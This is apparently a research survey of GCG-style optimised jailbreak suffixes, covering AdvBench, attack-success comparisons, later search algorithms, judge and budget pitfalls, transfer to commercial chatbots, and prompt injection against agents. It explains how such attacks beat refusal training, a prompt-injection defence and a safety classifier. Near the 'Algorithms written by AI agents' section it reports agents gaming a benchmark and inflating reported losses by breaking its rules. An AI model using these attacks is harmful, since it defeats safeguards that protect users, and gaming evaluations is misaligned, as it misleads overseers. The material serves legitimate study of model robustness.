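GCG optimises for several models in the same way, by adding up their losses. This is easy when the models share a vocabulary, as the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of Vicuna do. The gradient over a one-hot vector has one number per vocabulary token in both models, so GCG can add the two gradients entry by entry. An attack that took its steps in embedding space could not do this, because the models have different embedding vectors for the same token.

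The suffixes looked mostly like gibberish, but some had readable parts. One included a phrase that roughly instructed the model to do what the attack was optimising for, even though the search started from arbitrary text and nothing in the objective favoured readable text. Zou and colleagues had the impression that readable parts appeared more often when they optimised over several requests and models.

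### AdvBench

To measure success, Zou and colleagues built AdvBench, a test set with two parts. One has 500 harmful strings, such as threats and false claims, which range from 3 to 44 tokens long and average 16. The other has 500 harmful behaviours, which are instructions a chatbot should decline, on subjects such as cybercrime, discrimination and dangerous advice. According to the survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), later versions grew to 574 strings and 520 instructions.

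In the tests that use strings, the attack controls the user's entire message and succeeds only if the model outputs the exact text. Since the attacker already has the text, this measures control over the model. In the tests that use instructions, the attack controls only the suffix and succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply, which a person sometimes has to judge. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that succeed.

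The team wrote only 100 of the strings and 50 of the instructions by hand. A version of Vicuna without refusals generated the rest. In each round, the team gave it five of the handwritten examples, and it produced ten new ones. Some of the generated examples closely resemble each other. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) uses only 50 of the instructions, a subset other researchers had selected to remove duplicates and near-duplicates.

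### Results on Vicuna and Llama 2

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. All four methods optimised 20 tokens for 500 steps. PEZ and GBDA worked on 16 sequences in parallel and kept the best. The first two columns of results below show attacks optimised separately for each of 100 strings and 100 requests. The last two show a single suffix optimised on 25 requests and tested on 100 others.

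| Model | Method | Exact strings | One suffix per request | Shared suffix, 25 training requests | Shared suffix, 100 held-out requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Vicuna-7B | PEZ | 0% | 11% | 4% | 3% |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | PEZ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
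| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |

The methods differed most clearly in eliciting the exact strings. GCG elicited 88% of them from Vicuna and 57% from Llama-2-7B-Chat, while AutoPrompt elicited 25% and 3%. PEZ and GBDA, the two methods based on continuous relaxation, elicited none from either model.

On ordinary requests to Vicuna, though, AutoPrompt did as well as GCG, with each method's shared suffix working on 98% of the held-out requests. GCG's better search therefore can't explain why attacks on Vicuna suddenly succeeded, since AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, also succeeded once it had the new objective. In June, ARCA had made a Vicuna model produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of trials. That task was harder because the phrase had to appear in the middle of a harmless conversation, whereas any attempt to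 comply counted as a success on AdvBench. The change of goal probably accounts for much of the jump in success rates.

GCG's search made a large difference on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where its shared suffix worked on 84% of the held-out requests, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt's. GCG succeeded on only 56% when it made a separate suffix for each request, which Zou and colleagues overstated as "a vast majority of instances". The shared suffix did better even though it was made for 25 other requests. This may be because the shared search uses many more runs of the model, and a gradient summed over many requests may be a better guide than the gradient for one.

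The shared-suffix rates also come from one suffix per model and method, so luck could have affected them. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes 1,200 suffixes made with GCG for Gemma2-2B, a small chat model from Google, each optimised for a single AdvBench request. Most also worked on other requests, but some were much stronger than others, and a suffix had to work on only 2% of the requests tested to count as universal.

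The held-out test may also be easier than it sounds. Its 100 requests came from the same generated collection as the 25 training requests, so some could be near-copies. A suffix would need to work on requests from a different source to show that it generalises widely.

Other teams got different success rates. Jain and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, another open chat model, with the same suffix length and number of steps. The suffixes succeeded 79% of the time on Vicuna and 96% on Guanaco. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), GCG's success rate on Llama-2 was only 2%. These figures depend heavily on the requests, the settings and the judge, so the percentages in the table are best read as results of one set-up.

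### Why the attack came so late

GCG differs so little from AutoPrompt that Zou and colleagues asked why nobody had succeeded earlier. They suggested that research on text attacks had concentrated on fooling classifiers, where an attack has to preserve the meaning of the text. Adding a string of gibberish isn't a valid attack under that rule, but it is against a chatbot, since no added text should make the model answer a harmful request.

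This fits HotFlip's poor results with whole words, but it doesn't explain everything. Universal triggers dropped the rule in 2019, AutoPrompt never had it, and Carlini and colleagues allowed any tokens in their attacks on Vicuna. Zou and colleagues presented the explanation as a guess and added that language models had only recently become capable enough for anyone to want harmful answers from them. The late arrival of suitable targets seems at least as important. Vicuna appeared in March 2023 and Llama 2 in July, the same month as GCG.

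The team also found informally that breaking the models was fairly trivial when the attack could use any embedding vectors, including ones that belong to no token. Like the image attacks, this suggests that the main obstacle with text is the search for real tokens.

### Forcing other outputs

The loss can be used with any target text, whether or not it is harmful or expresses agreement. Geiping and colleagues used GCG to make models output many kinds of text. In one harmless case, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused to repeat a sequence of digits, claiming that they were toxic and could promote illegal activity. With 256 optimised tokens in the prompt, it produced the digits every time. In another test, a model acting as a customer-service assistant promised a refund despite instructions never to give one.

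These results suggest that an optimised input can override other behaviours besides refusals. An attacker who can search over the input seems to have considerable control over the model's output, so fixing refusals alone would leave much of the problem in place.

### What two small models can show about refusal training

Carlini and colleagues had left open whether a string of real tokens could break a text model with refusal training. GCG showed that such strings exist for Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, and that a search can find them in a few hundred thousand runs of the model. This conclusion holds despite most of the doubts about exact percentages, because it needs only some clear successes. It also confirms that the low attack success rates in June were a poor measure of Vicuna's robustness.

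Vicuna was not a demanding test of refusal training. The research group LMSYS made it by fine-tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations shared by ChatGPT users, so it probably learned to refuse largely by imitating ChatGPT. LMSYS acknowledged in its announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), that it had not optimised the model enough to guarantee safety.

Meta gave Llama 2 much more safety training, and *Llama 2* (2023) describes three kinds. The developers fine-tuned the model on adversarial prompts paired with safe replies. They then ran reinforcement learning from human feedback with harder adversarial prompts and a separate reward model for safety. Finally, they generated replies with a safety instruction placed before the prompt, and trained the model to reply the same way without the instruction.

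This extra training probably helped, since no method in the table did better on Llama-2-7B-Chat than on Vicuna. The two models also differ in their pre-training data and in other ways, though, so the comparison isn't clean. The apparent size of the benefit depends on the attack. Llama-2-7B-Chat resisted AutoPrompt's shared suffix on 65% of the held-out requests and GCG's on 16%. A stronger attack might lower the 16% again, so it is at best an upper estimate of how often the model would resist this kind of attack.

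Neither model had trained on optimised suffixes. Zou and colleagues noted that developers aimed most safety training at tricks that people try by hand. The experiments therefore show that this kind of training doesn't extend to gibberish optimised by an algorithm. They don't show whether a model would resist the attack if its developers used GCG against it during training and taught it to refuse anyway, a question Zou and colleagues left open.

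The success rates are also weak evidence of how much harm the answers could do. A reply counted as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt, whether or not its instructions would have worked, and models of this size make many mistakes. The results also may not hold for larger models, which may understand harmful requests better and may have had much more safety training.

White-box success has limited practical importance in itself because, as Jain and colleagues pointed out, anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals with a little more fine-tuning instead of using a suffix. The attack is more worrying if suffixes found on open models also work on models whose weights are private. Zou and colleagues reported that theirs worked on several commercial chatbots, though at very different rates.

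## Comparisons of later attack algorithms

Researchers have published dozens of attack algorithms since GCG appeared in July 2023, and many of the papers report better results than GCG's. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) point out that each team measured its algorithm on different models and under different conditions, often together with other changes such as a new objective. So the results don't show how well each search works on its own. More controlled comparisons have since appeared, and some of them test whether GCG needs its gradient.

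### What the gradient contributes

Testing the candidates takes nearly all of GCG's computation, so dropping the gradient would save almost nothing. The gradient is worth using if it yields better candidates than random selection.

According to *Faster-GCG* (2024), the gradient gives useful guidance, but GCG wastes much of it. The best replacement token may not make the shortlist, and GCG samples from the shortlist uniformly, ignoring how the gradient ranks the tokens. About 6% of the suffixes GCG tested were repeats from earlier in the search.

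Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, compared GCG with a version that chose its candidates without the gradient. Both versions used the same starting tokens, number of candidates and number of steps. Their average loss curves were nearly identical, and the differences between them centred near zero. The researchers concluded that the gradient adds little because, as in the toy case with single-number embeddings, the replacement may be far from the current token.

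The test was meant to explain why GCG almost always failed against SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes a model to ignore instructions hidden in the documents it reads. A model trained this way may have less informative gradients than an ordinary chat model, so the result may not hold for other models.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaced GCG's exact gradient with a prediction of it that takes less compute. The two versions had similar attack success rates on two standard sets of harmful requests, which suggests that a rough gradient is good enough. Random suffixes had much lower success rates wherever the attack worked at all, but they involved no search, so this comparison shows the value of the search as a whole and not of the gradient.

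*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) describes an attack, first published in 2024, that does not use gradients. The attack places the request inside a handwritten prompt and adds a suffix, which it improves by random search. At each step, it changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix and keeps the change if the model becomes more likely to begin its reply with a chosen word of agreement. The attack needs only the probabilities of the model's output tokens, which some companies' services returned along with the reply.

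On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the handwritten prompt alone failed on all 50 requests from AdvBench. Adding random search raised the success rate to 50%. Starting the search for a difficult request from a suffix that had worked on an easier one raised it to 100%. Andriushchenko and colleagues also reported 100% success on other models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, although the handwritten prompt was enough for GPT-3.5.

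These scores describe models from 2023 and 2024 and are a poor guide to current ones. They show that an attacker who could see output probabilities did not need gradients to break models of that generation. One run of random search tried at most 10,000 changes, compared with GCG's 256,000 tests, but this doesn't show that random search is as efficient as GCG's search, because the handwritten prompt probably made its task much easier.

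*Claudini* (2026) removed this kind of advantage in a comparison of 33 algorithms published between 2019 and 2026. Each algorithm had the same amount of computation to find a 15-token suffix that would make a model output a random string of ten tokens. A random string has no meaning for an attack to exploit, unlike a word of agreement, which can lead the model to give a full answer. The team also removed components designed for jailbreaks, including the handwritten prompt.

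GCG's final loss averaged 4.43 over five open models, compared with 12.33 for Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search. The other three algorithms that *Claudini* classes as gradient-free also did worse than GCG on every model. These gradient-free algorithms differ from GCG in more than the gradient, so the results don't directly contradict Pandya and colleagues. But two algorithms that follow the gradient directly, without testing hundreds of token swaps, did about as well as GCG, which would be hard to explain if the gradient were useless. The gradient seems to give rough but valuable guidance on ordinary models.

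### Changes to the search

Most of GCG's successors keep its objective and try to search more efficiently. MAC uses momentum, averaging each gradient with those from earlier steps so that one misleading gradient has less influence on the shortlist. Probe sampling screens the candidates with a much smaller model, then tests only the promising ones on the target model.

Two different algorithms share the name I-GCG. Li and colleagues' 2024 version adjusts the gradient as it passes back through the network's layers. Jia and colleagues' 2025 version can change several tokens in one step, varies the wording of the target opening, and starts its search on difficult requests from suffixes that worked on easier ones. *Claudini* uses the name for Li and colleagues' algorithm and calls the other MC-GCG.

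GCG keeps only one suffix after each step, but the suffix with the lowest loss at that step may not lead to the best one later. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) address this in *Breadth Beats Depth* with BOSS, a method that divides GCG's usual 500 steps between ten short runs and longer continuations of the four most promising.

BOSS also changes how the search ranks suffixes meant for many requests. GCG ranks them by average loss, which can favour a suffix that works on fewer requests. Suppose an attack succeeds whenever the loss is below 1.5. A suffix with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 5 on four requests has an average loss of 1.325 and works on three of them, while a suffix with a loss of 1.4 on each has a higher average loss but works on all four. BOSS therefore gives extra weight to the requests with the highest losses and favours suffixes that bring many requests below a threshold.

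With these changes, GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. The rate was 55.0% when BOSS used the new ranking only to decide which runs to continue, and 65.2% when it used the ranking only to choose the final suffix. Choosing the final suffix by average loss, as GCG does, therefore seems to lower the success rate substantially.

### The return of continuous relaxation

In Zou and colleagues' experiments, GBDA and PEZ almost never broke Llama-2-7B-Chat, which made continuous relaxation look unpromising. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) returned to the approach. Like GBDA, its attack optimises a weight for every token at each position, but after each step it projects the weights back to a valid set of probabilities, just as PGD on images projects the perturbation back within its size limit. A further projection concentrates the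 weight on fewer tokens, which narrowed the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to 10. The attack matched GCG with as little as a tenth of the computation.

ADC, another relaxation method from 2024, starts with weights spread across many tokens and gradually forces each position towards a single token. *Claudini* compared the methods under equal budgets, and PGD and ADC performed about as well as GCG, with average losses of 4.44 and 4.47. PGD therefore lost its efficiency advantage on this task, but both methods did much better than GBDA and PEZ, whose losses were about 11.

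ADC's loss varied widely between models, which its average does not show. It had the lowest loss of any algorithm in the comparison on Gemma-2-2B (0.27), but its loss of 8.62 on Qwen-2.5-7B was worse than GCG's 7.62. An attacker or tester who relied on one algorithm could therefore badly misjudge how vulnerable some models are.

### New objectives, positions and wording

A model may be unlikely to use GCG's fixed opening even when it complies. In 2025, Geisler and colleagues replaced this target with one based on REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Their attack samples replies from the model, has a judge model score how harmful they are, and changes the suffix to make high-scoring replies more probable. This optimizes directly for harmful replies, whatever their wording, but the attack has to generate and score replies during the search.

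The REINFORCE version of GCG ranked near the bottom in *Claudini*. This is weak evidence against the method, because *Claudini* had to replace the judge with a count of matching tokens. The test's targets were random strings, which can't be harmful. *Claudini* warns that a low rank in its test does not mean an algorithm is weak at jailbreaking.

Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, compared strings optimised to go before the request with strings optimised to go after it, on five open models. The strings placed before the request succeeded more often on Qwen2.5-7B (60%, against 45% for those placed after) but less often on Mistral-7B (71% against 94%).

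Eddoubi and colleagues then tried every string in both positions and counted a success if either worked. For strings optimised to go first, this raised the success rate on Vicuna from 83% to 99%. They concluded that tests with a fixed position underestimate the risk. That's reasonable, since an attacker can try both positions, but some of the gain could come from having two attempts instead of one.

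Other researchers have tried to make the optimised text readable, because a simple filter can often detect gibberish. Adding a penalty for unnatural text to the loss can stop the attack from reaching its target. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier et al., 2026) instead takes candidates from a diffusion language model, which fills gaps in a text using the words on both sides, so the candidates already fit their context. The attack then tests them on the target model, much as in GCG.

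This method needs the target's output probabilities but not its gradients, and it had a higher success rate than GCG on all four models the team attacked. This is another sign that good candidates don't have to come from the target's gradient. But the method also used judge models to choose its final prompt from several that worked, and GCG did not.

### How scoring and budgets distort comparisons

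Many studies count an attack as successful if the reply contains no phrase from a list of refusals, such as "I'm sorry". This check takes little compute, but a reply can avoid every phrase and still be nonsense or off topic. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) scored the same attacks by phrase matching and with GPT-4o as a judge. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, GCG's success rate was 93.3% by phrase matching and 62.6% according to the judge. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%.

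The choice of scoring method can also create the appearance of progress. Tan and colleagues tried a variant of GCG that sometimes accepts a slightly worse suffix to avoid getting stuck. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, it raised the success rate measured by phrase matching from 68.7% to 73.6%, but when GPT-4o scored the responses, the difference between the two algorithms was within the margin of error.

Two judges can also rank the same attacks differently. Turbal and colleagues used one judge that gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reply is harmful, and another that scores from 0 to 1 how fully the reply answers the request. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the Inpainting attack succeeded 85% of the time and TAP 33% under the yes-or-no judge. Under the other judge, TAP averaged 0.51 and Inpainting 0.43. Judges also make errors. When Andriushchenko and colleagues checked replies by hand, they found that GPT-4 had wrongly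 counted successes around 20% of the time on one model and less than 5% of the time on the others.

Unequal budgets cause similar problems. The team that applied PGD to text tried 128 combinations of settings each for its own attack and GBDA. Because of limited memory, the team ran GCG with 256 candidates per step on Vicuna models and 160 on Falcon models, instead of the original 512. Turbal and colleagues gave each attack one hour and stored the target models' weights at reduced precision. GCG scored 0% on Llama-3-8B in this setup and 25% when they restored the normal precision.

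Baselines can also be weak because nobody has tuned their settings. *Claudini* measured this effect by automatically searching for better settings for 25 of the earlier algorithms, with 100 trials each on Qwen-2.5-7B. The table gives the average loss on five models, where lower is better. A dash means *Claudini* does not list a tuned result.

| Algorithm | Loss with default settings | Loss after tuning |
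|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' I-GCG, one component only | 3.23 | 2.97 |
| Li and colleagues' I-GCG, complete | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| MAC (momentum) | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| Jia and colleagues' I-GCG | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| Probe sampling | 4.10 | – |
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| PGD on text | 4.44 | – |
| ADC | 4.47 | 6.03 |
| AutoPrompt | 9.24 | – |
| GBDA | 11.01 | – |
| PEZ | 11.21 | – |
| Random search | 12.33 | – |

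GCG with tuned settings reaches a loss of 3.26, nearly matching the 3.23 of the best later algorithm with default settings. A paper that compared a tuned new algorithm with GCG's defaults could therefore report a large gain from tuning alone. Some of the later progress is probably real, since three successors still beat tuned GCG after being tuned themselves, by margins ranging from narrow to clear. But the losses vary a good deal between target strings, so small differences in the table mean little.

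Gains from tuning on one model can also fail to transfer to another. Tuning ADC on Qwen-2.5-7B improved its results on that model but raised its loss on Llama-2-7B from 6.63 to 10.89. The ranking of algorithms changes between studies. Jia and colleagues' I-GCG did better than GCG in *Claudini*, but Xiao and colleagues measured success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat of 29.8% for I-GCG and 43.7% for GCG. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 algorithms at matched computation and found that some rarely used methods beat the common defaults.

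### Algorithms written by AI agents

*Claudini* mainly tested whether AI agents could write better attack algorithms than people had. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in most experiments, received the code and results of the 33 earlier algorithms. In each of about 100 rounds, it wrote a new algorithm, ran it within the fixed budget and read the result. The team moved the agent to a new target model when progress stalled, and scored its algorithms on strings the agent had not seen.

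The best agent-written algorithm had an average loss of 1.85 over the five models, compared with 2.51 for the best automatically tuned earlier algorithm. The gap was widest on Qwen-2.5-7B, where one agent-written algorithm reached 0.27 and the best tuned one 2.24. But on Llama-2-7B, the same agent-written algorithm had a loss of 4.49, worse than plain GCG's 4.15. The comparison also isn't quite even, because the agent developed its algorithms on three models and the automatic tuning used only one. That could explain some of the difference in the averages, but not the gap on Qwen-2.5-7B.

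The team then tried the algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a 70-billion-weight model adversarially trained against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads for someone else. The attack had to make the model output one harmless word instead of following the user's instruction. The best agent-written algorithms succeeded on all 50 test instructions. The best tuned earlier algorithm succeeded on 82%, so tuning existing algorithms was enough to defeat the defence most of the time. The agents had developed their algorithms on unrelated models, using only random strings, so the improvement was not specific to one target. In a separate experiment, agent-written algorithms also got past an open safety classifier more often than any earlier algorithm did.

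Most of the gains came from recombining parts of existing methods. The strongest algorithm from Claude merged two versions of ADC with the gradient adjustment from Li and colleagues' I-GCG, and most of the later versions only changed settings. The few new ideas were mostly ways to make progress after the loss had stopped falling, such as replacing some tokens at random.

Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse with less access to earlier work. When the team gave it only GCG and an internet connection, its best loss on the development strings was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the whole collection. Kimi K2.6 produced an algorithm about as good as Claude's, while GLM-5.1 did not beat the best tuned earlier algorithm. *Claudini* treats these results as a lower bound on what such agents can do, because its set-up made them run a complete attack each time and left little room to explore partial ideas.

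Some agents also gamed the benchmark. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found that it could copy the target string into the starting suffix, because the suffix was longer than the target. The test rules allowed this, but it did not improve the search, and the team excluded that version from the main comparison. Its results on Meta-SecAlign were worse than those of the tuned earlier algorithms.

Once real improvements ran out in the classifier experiment, Claude began to lower its reported loss by using longer suffixes than the rules allowed, searching for lucky random starting points, and starting each run from the best suffix of the previous one. The loss on its development target fell sharply, but these tricks did not help on the held-out requests.

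## Transfer to models the attacker cannot inspect

The companies behind the best-known chatbots keep their models' weights private, so an attacker who uses GCG has to optimise a suffix on open models and hope that it transfers. The suffixes Zou and colleagues made in 2023 worked on several commercial chatbots, but most later tests have found much less transfer. Researchers have since tried to work out when and why suffixes transfer.

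### The 2023 test on commercial chatbots

Zou and colleagues noted an earlier case of transfer between language models, in which about half of a set of prompts that ARCA had optimised on GPT-2 also worked on davinci-002, a later OpenAI model. Their own test was more ambitious because the targets had refusal training.

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" used GCG to optimise three suffixes on the same 25 harmful requests. It optimised two of them on the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of Vicuna, with different random choices each time, and the third on those models plus the two Guanaco models of the same sizes. The paper then tested 388 other harmful requests, with and without the suffixes, on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, and Google's PaLM-2.

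| What the team sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request and an instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request and the better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Request and the Vicuna–Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
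| Request and all three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Ensemble: at least one of these suffixes worked | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The best-known figures are the ensemble ones, which count a request as successful if any of the three suffixes worked, or if all three worked when joined together, so each chatbot had up to four chances to comply. This is a fair measure of what a determined attacker could do, but it overstates how well any one suffix transfers. On GPT-4, the best single suffix worked on 34.5% of requests.

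The attack had even more chances against PaLM-2, whose replies varied between attempts. The team collected eight replies per prompt and counted a success if any complied, so the ensemble allowed up to 32 replies per request. If each reply had the same independent chance of complying, a 3.3% chance would be enough to produce the 66.0% in the table. Even so, the suffixes clearly had an effect, because PaLM-2 answered none of the plain requests.

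Elsewhere in the same paper, Zou and colleagues report different success rates of 87.9% on GPT-3.5 and 53.6% on GPT-4, and in the introduction they give "up to 84%" for the two models together. The figures for PaLM-2 and Claude 2 are the same throughout. A safe summary for GPT-4 is that the combined attack worked on about half of the requests.

Joining the suffixes greatly raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which often failed to interpret the long string and responded with a request for clarification. GPT-3.5 also answered nearly all of the requests it had still refused after one member of the team spent up to 30 seconds rewording each one.

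### The distillation hypothesis

Zou and colleagues suggested that success rates differ so much between companies because Vicuna is in some sense a distilled version of GPT-3.5. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and Vicuna was trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT. Image researchers already knew that attacks transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between independently trained models. Papernot and colleagues had relied on this in 2016 with their substitute classifiers.

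If this is right, the rates for GPT-3.5 are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work against a model that nobody had distilled. Claude 2's low rate might also be due more to Vicuna having been trained on the outputs of another company's chatbot than to better refusal training. Zou and colleagues said that the ultimate test would be to distil Claude and GPT-4 in the same way and see whether the attacks worked better.

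Their own data only partly support the idea. The two suffixes optimised only on Vicuna did about as well on GPT-4 and PaLM-2 as on GPT-3.5, even though Vicuna had not learned from PaLM-2. However, the attack had eight tries per request on PaLM-2. A suffix the team optimised on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs transferred better than suffixes from other source models, but they reported this as an average over a group of private models, so it doesn't show whether Claude itself became easier to attack.

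Zou and colleagues also found that a longer search can reduce transfer. In their 500-step run with four source models, the success rate on private models rose during the first half, as the loss fell sharply, then declined during the second half, as the loss levelled off. They interpreted the decline as a sign of overfitting, in which the suffix comes to depend on features of the four source models that other models don't share.

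### Repeating the test on open models

Results on commercial chatbots are hard to check, because companies can change a model or put filters around it without telling anyone. Zou and colleagues had also shown their results to the companies before publishing, and expected their examples to stop working. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) therefore ran most of their tests on 13 open models. They used the same source models as Zou and colleagues and made three suffixes for each combination. They measured how much a suffix raised the success rate over plain requests, and judged success with Llama Guard, a model that classifies replies as harmful or harmless.

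Suffixes optimised on Vicuna alone transferred to Guanaco-7B, and some transferred to MPT-7B-Chat, another open chat model. But on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and Starling-7B-β, the average increase was zero. The test was easy because the team evaluated the suffixes on the same 25 requests it had used to optimise them.

Most of the models that resisted had safety training based on preferences between replies. The Llama 2, Gemma and Starling models received this training through RLHF or a related method, while most of the others learned only from example replies. OpenChat-3.5-7B was an exception, since it learned only from example replies and still resisted.

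Meade and colleagues then optimised suffixes on the preference-trained models themselves, in nine combinations. None of these transferred reliably to other models, not even between the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2's chat model. However, the attack had barely worked on the source models. Suffixes optimised on the 13-billion-weight version raised the success rate on that model by an average of only 4 percentage points. Because the suffixes had so little effect to transfer, this experiment is better evidence that good suffixes are hard to find than that they fail to transfer.

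Another of their experiments is relevant to the distillation hypothesis. They fine-tuned a base version of Llama 2, which had no chat training, on replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The imitator gave harmful replies to only 0.2% of plain requests, averaged over five test sets, which made it look about as safe as the original. But suffixes optimised on it succeeded within the first few steps of the search, while the original resisted for much longer. Vicuna also learned to refuse by imitation, which may help explain why it was so easy to optimise suffixes on.

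Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They conclude that most GCG runs fail to produce a suffix that works on a majority of other models, though they do not rule out a transferable suffix for the models that resisted. The 2023 result for GPT-3.5 therefore holds up, but it was a poor predictor of transfer to other models.

### Prompt injection across model families

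More recent evidence comes from prompt injections (hidden instructions) aimed at agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or banking software. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GCG on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to optimise 15 tokens before and 15 tokens after the attacker's instruction. They optimised some strings for one task and others, the universal strings, over 18 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal.

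They then tested the strings on seven other models, using 20 task combinations and only strings from runs that had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B. The simulated environment checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's action, so the results did not depend on a judge that could be misled.

| Model | Single-task strings | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
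| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

On Qwen3-32B, the universal strings kept about three quarters of their original success rate, while the single-task strings kept 40%. A search for one string that works on many tasks probably relies less on details of the source model. But the optimised tokens may not account for all of the transfer within the Qwen family. On Qwen3-4B, the attacker's instruction alone succeeded about 25% of the time in tasks with a messaging tool and about 20% in banking tasks, though almost never in the other two kinds of task. The larger Qwen models might also have followed some of the instructions without the extra tokens.

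Hofer and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on model family and not purely on size. Transfer did drop sharply outside the Qwen family, and a Qwen model with 235 billion weights was far easier to attack than GPT-5-mini. However, every target from another family was also a commercial model from a leading company, so the test can't separate the effect of family from that of stronger safety training. Testing an open model of about Qwen3-4B's size from another family would help.

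GPT-5 is still vulnerable to some injections, despite the low rates. The team also tried TAP, a method in which another language model writes an injection, sees how the target responds, and revises it. TAP succeeded in only 4.7% of attempts on GPT-5, but across four runs it found at least one working injection for 30% of the task combinations. TAP had the advantage of querying GPT-5 during its search, while the transferred strings were developed without querying it.

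These results don't directly contradict the 2023 rates. Hijacking an agent requires a specific action with the right details, while overriding a refusal requires only an answer. Hofer and colleagues also optimised on a single source model, and acknowledge that using several, as Zou and colleagues did, might improve transfer. Still, the study doesn't support the idea that an attacker can now break leading commercial models with strings made on a small open one.

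### What predicts transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran something close to the test that Zou and colleagues had proposed. They first measured how similarly pairs of models represent text. They gave 10,000 harmless prompts to 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. For each prompt, they then listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in each model. The similarity of two models is the number of prompt–neighbour pairs found in both models' lists, divided by the number found in at least one. If two models share 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, their similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33.

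The team then tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model, combining 33 jailbreak methods with 313 harmful requests. Most of the prompts were not optimised suffixes. To measure a prompt's strength on the source model, the team averaged its score over ten replies, using a judge that rates how harmful and helpful each reply is. Strong prompts consistently tended to transfer among very similar models. Transfer varied widely among less similar models, so similarity seems sufficient but not necessary for transfer.

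To test whether similarity causes transfer rather than only correlating with it, Angell and colleagues used distillation to make some models more similar. They fine-tuned a smaller student model on a target model's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixed with the student's own refusals so that it would keep refusing. In one pair, this raised the similarity between Gemma-2-27B and its student, Qwen-2.5-14B, from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student transferred better to the target after distillation. GCG suffixes optimised on the distilled students also transferred better than those optimised on the original students.

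This supports the distillation hypothesis, and suggests that the target's ordinary answers are enough for an attacker, who doesn't need to see how it responds to harmful requests. However, the comparison is between a student before and after fine-tuning, so some of the gain could come from fine-tuning in general and not from the target's replies. Each transfer was scored by the best of ten replies, which raises the rates. The gains in transfer also did not closely follow the gains in similarity, which the team attributed to measuring similarity at only one layer of each model.

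Shared training data, shared representations and model family overlap as explanations, because models from one family often learn from much the same data, or from each other's outputs, which makes their representations alike. Angell and colleagues found that distilling one Llama model into another barely changed their similarity, probably because they were already close. Similarity within a family would also explain why strings made on Qwen3-4B worked on larger Qwen models. But nobody outside the companies can measure the similarity between Qwen3-4B and GPT-5 in the same way, so the explanation for the failures is still a guess.

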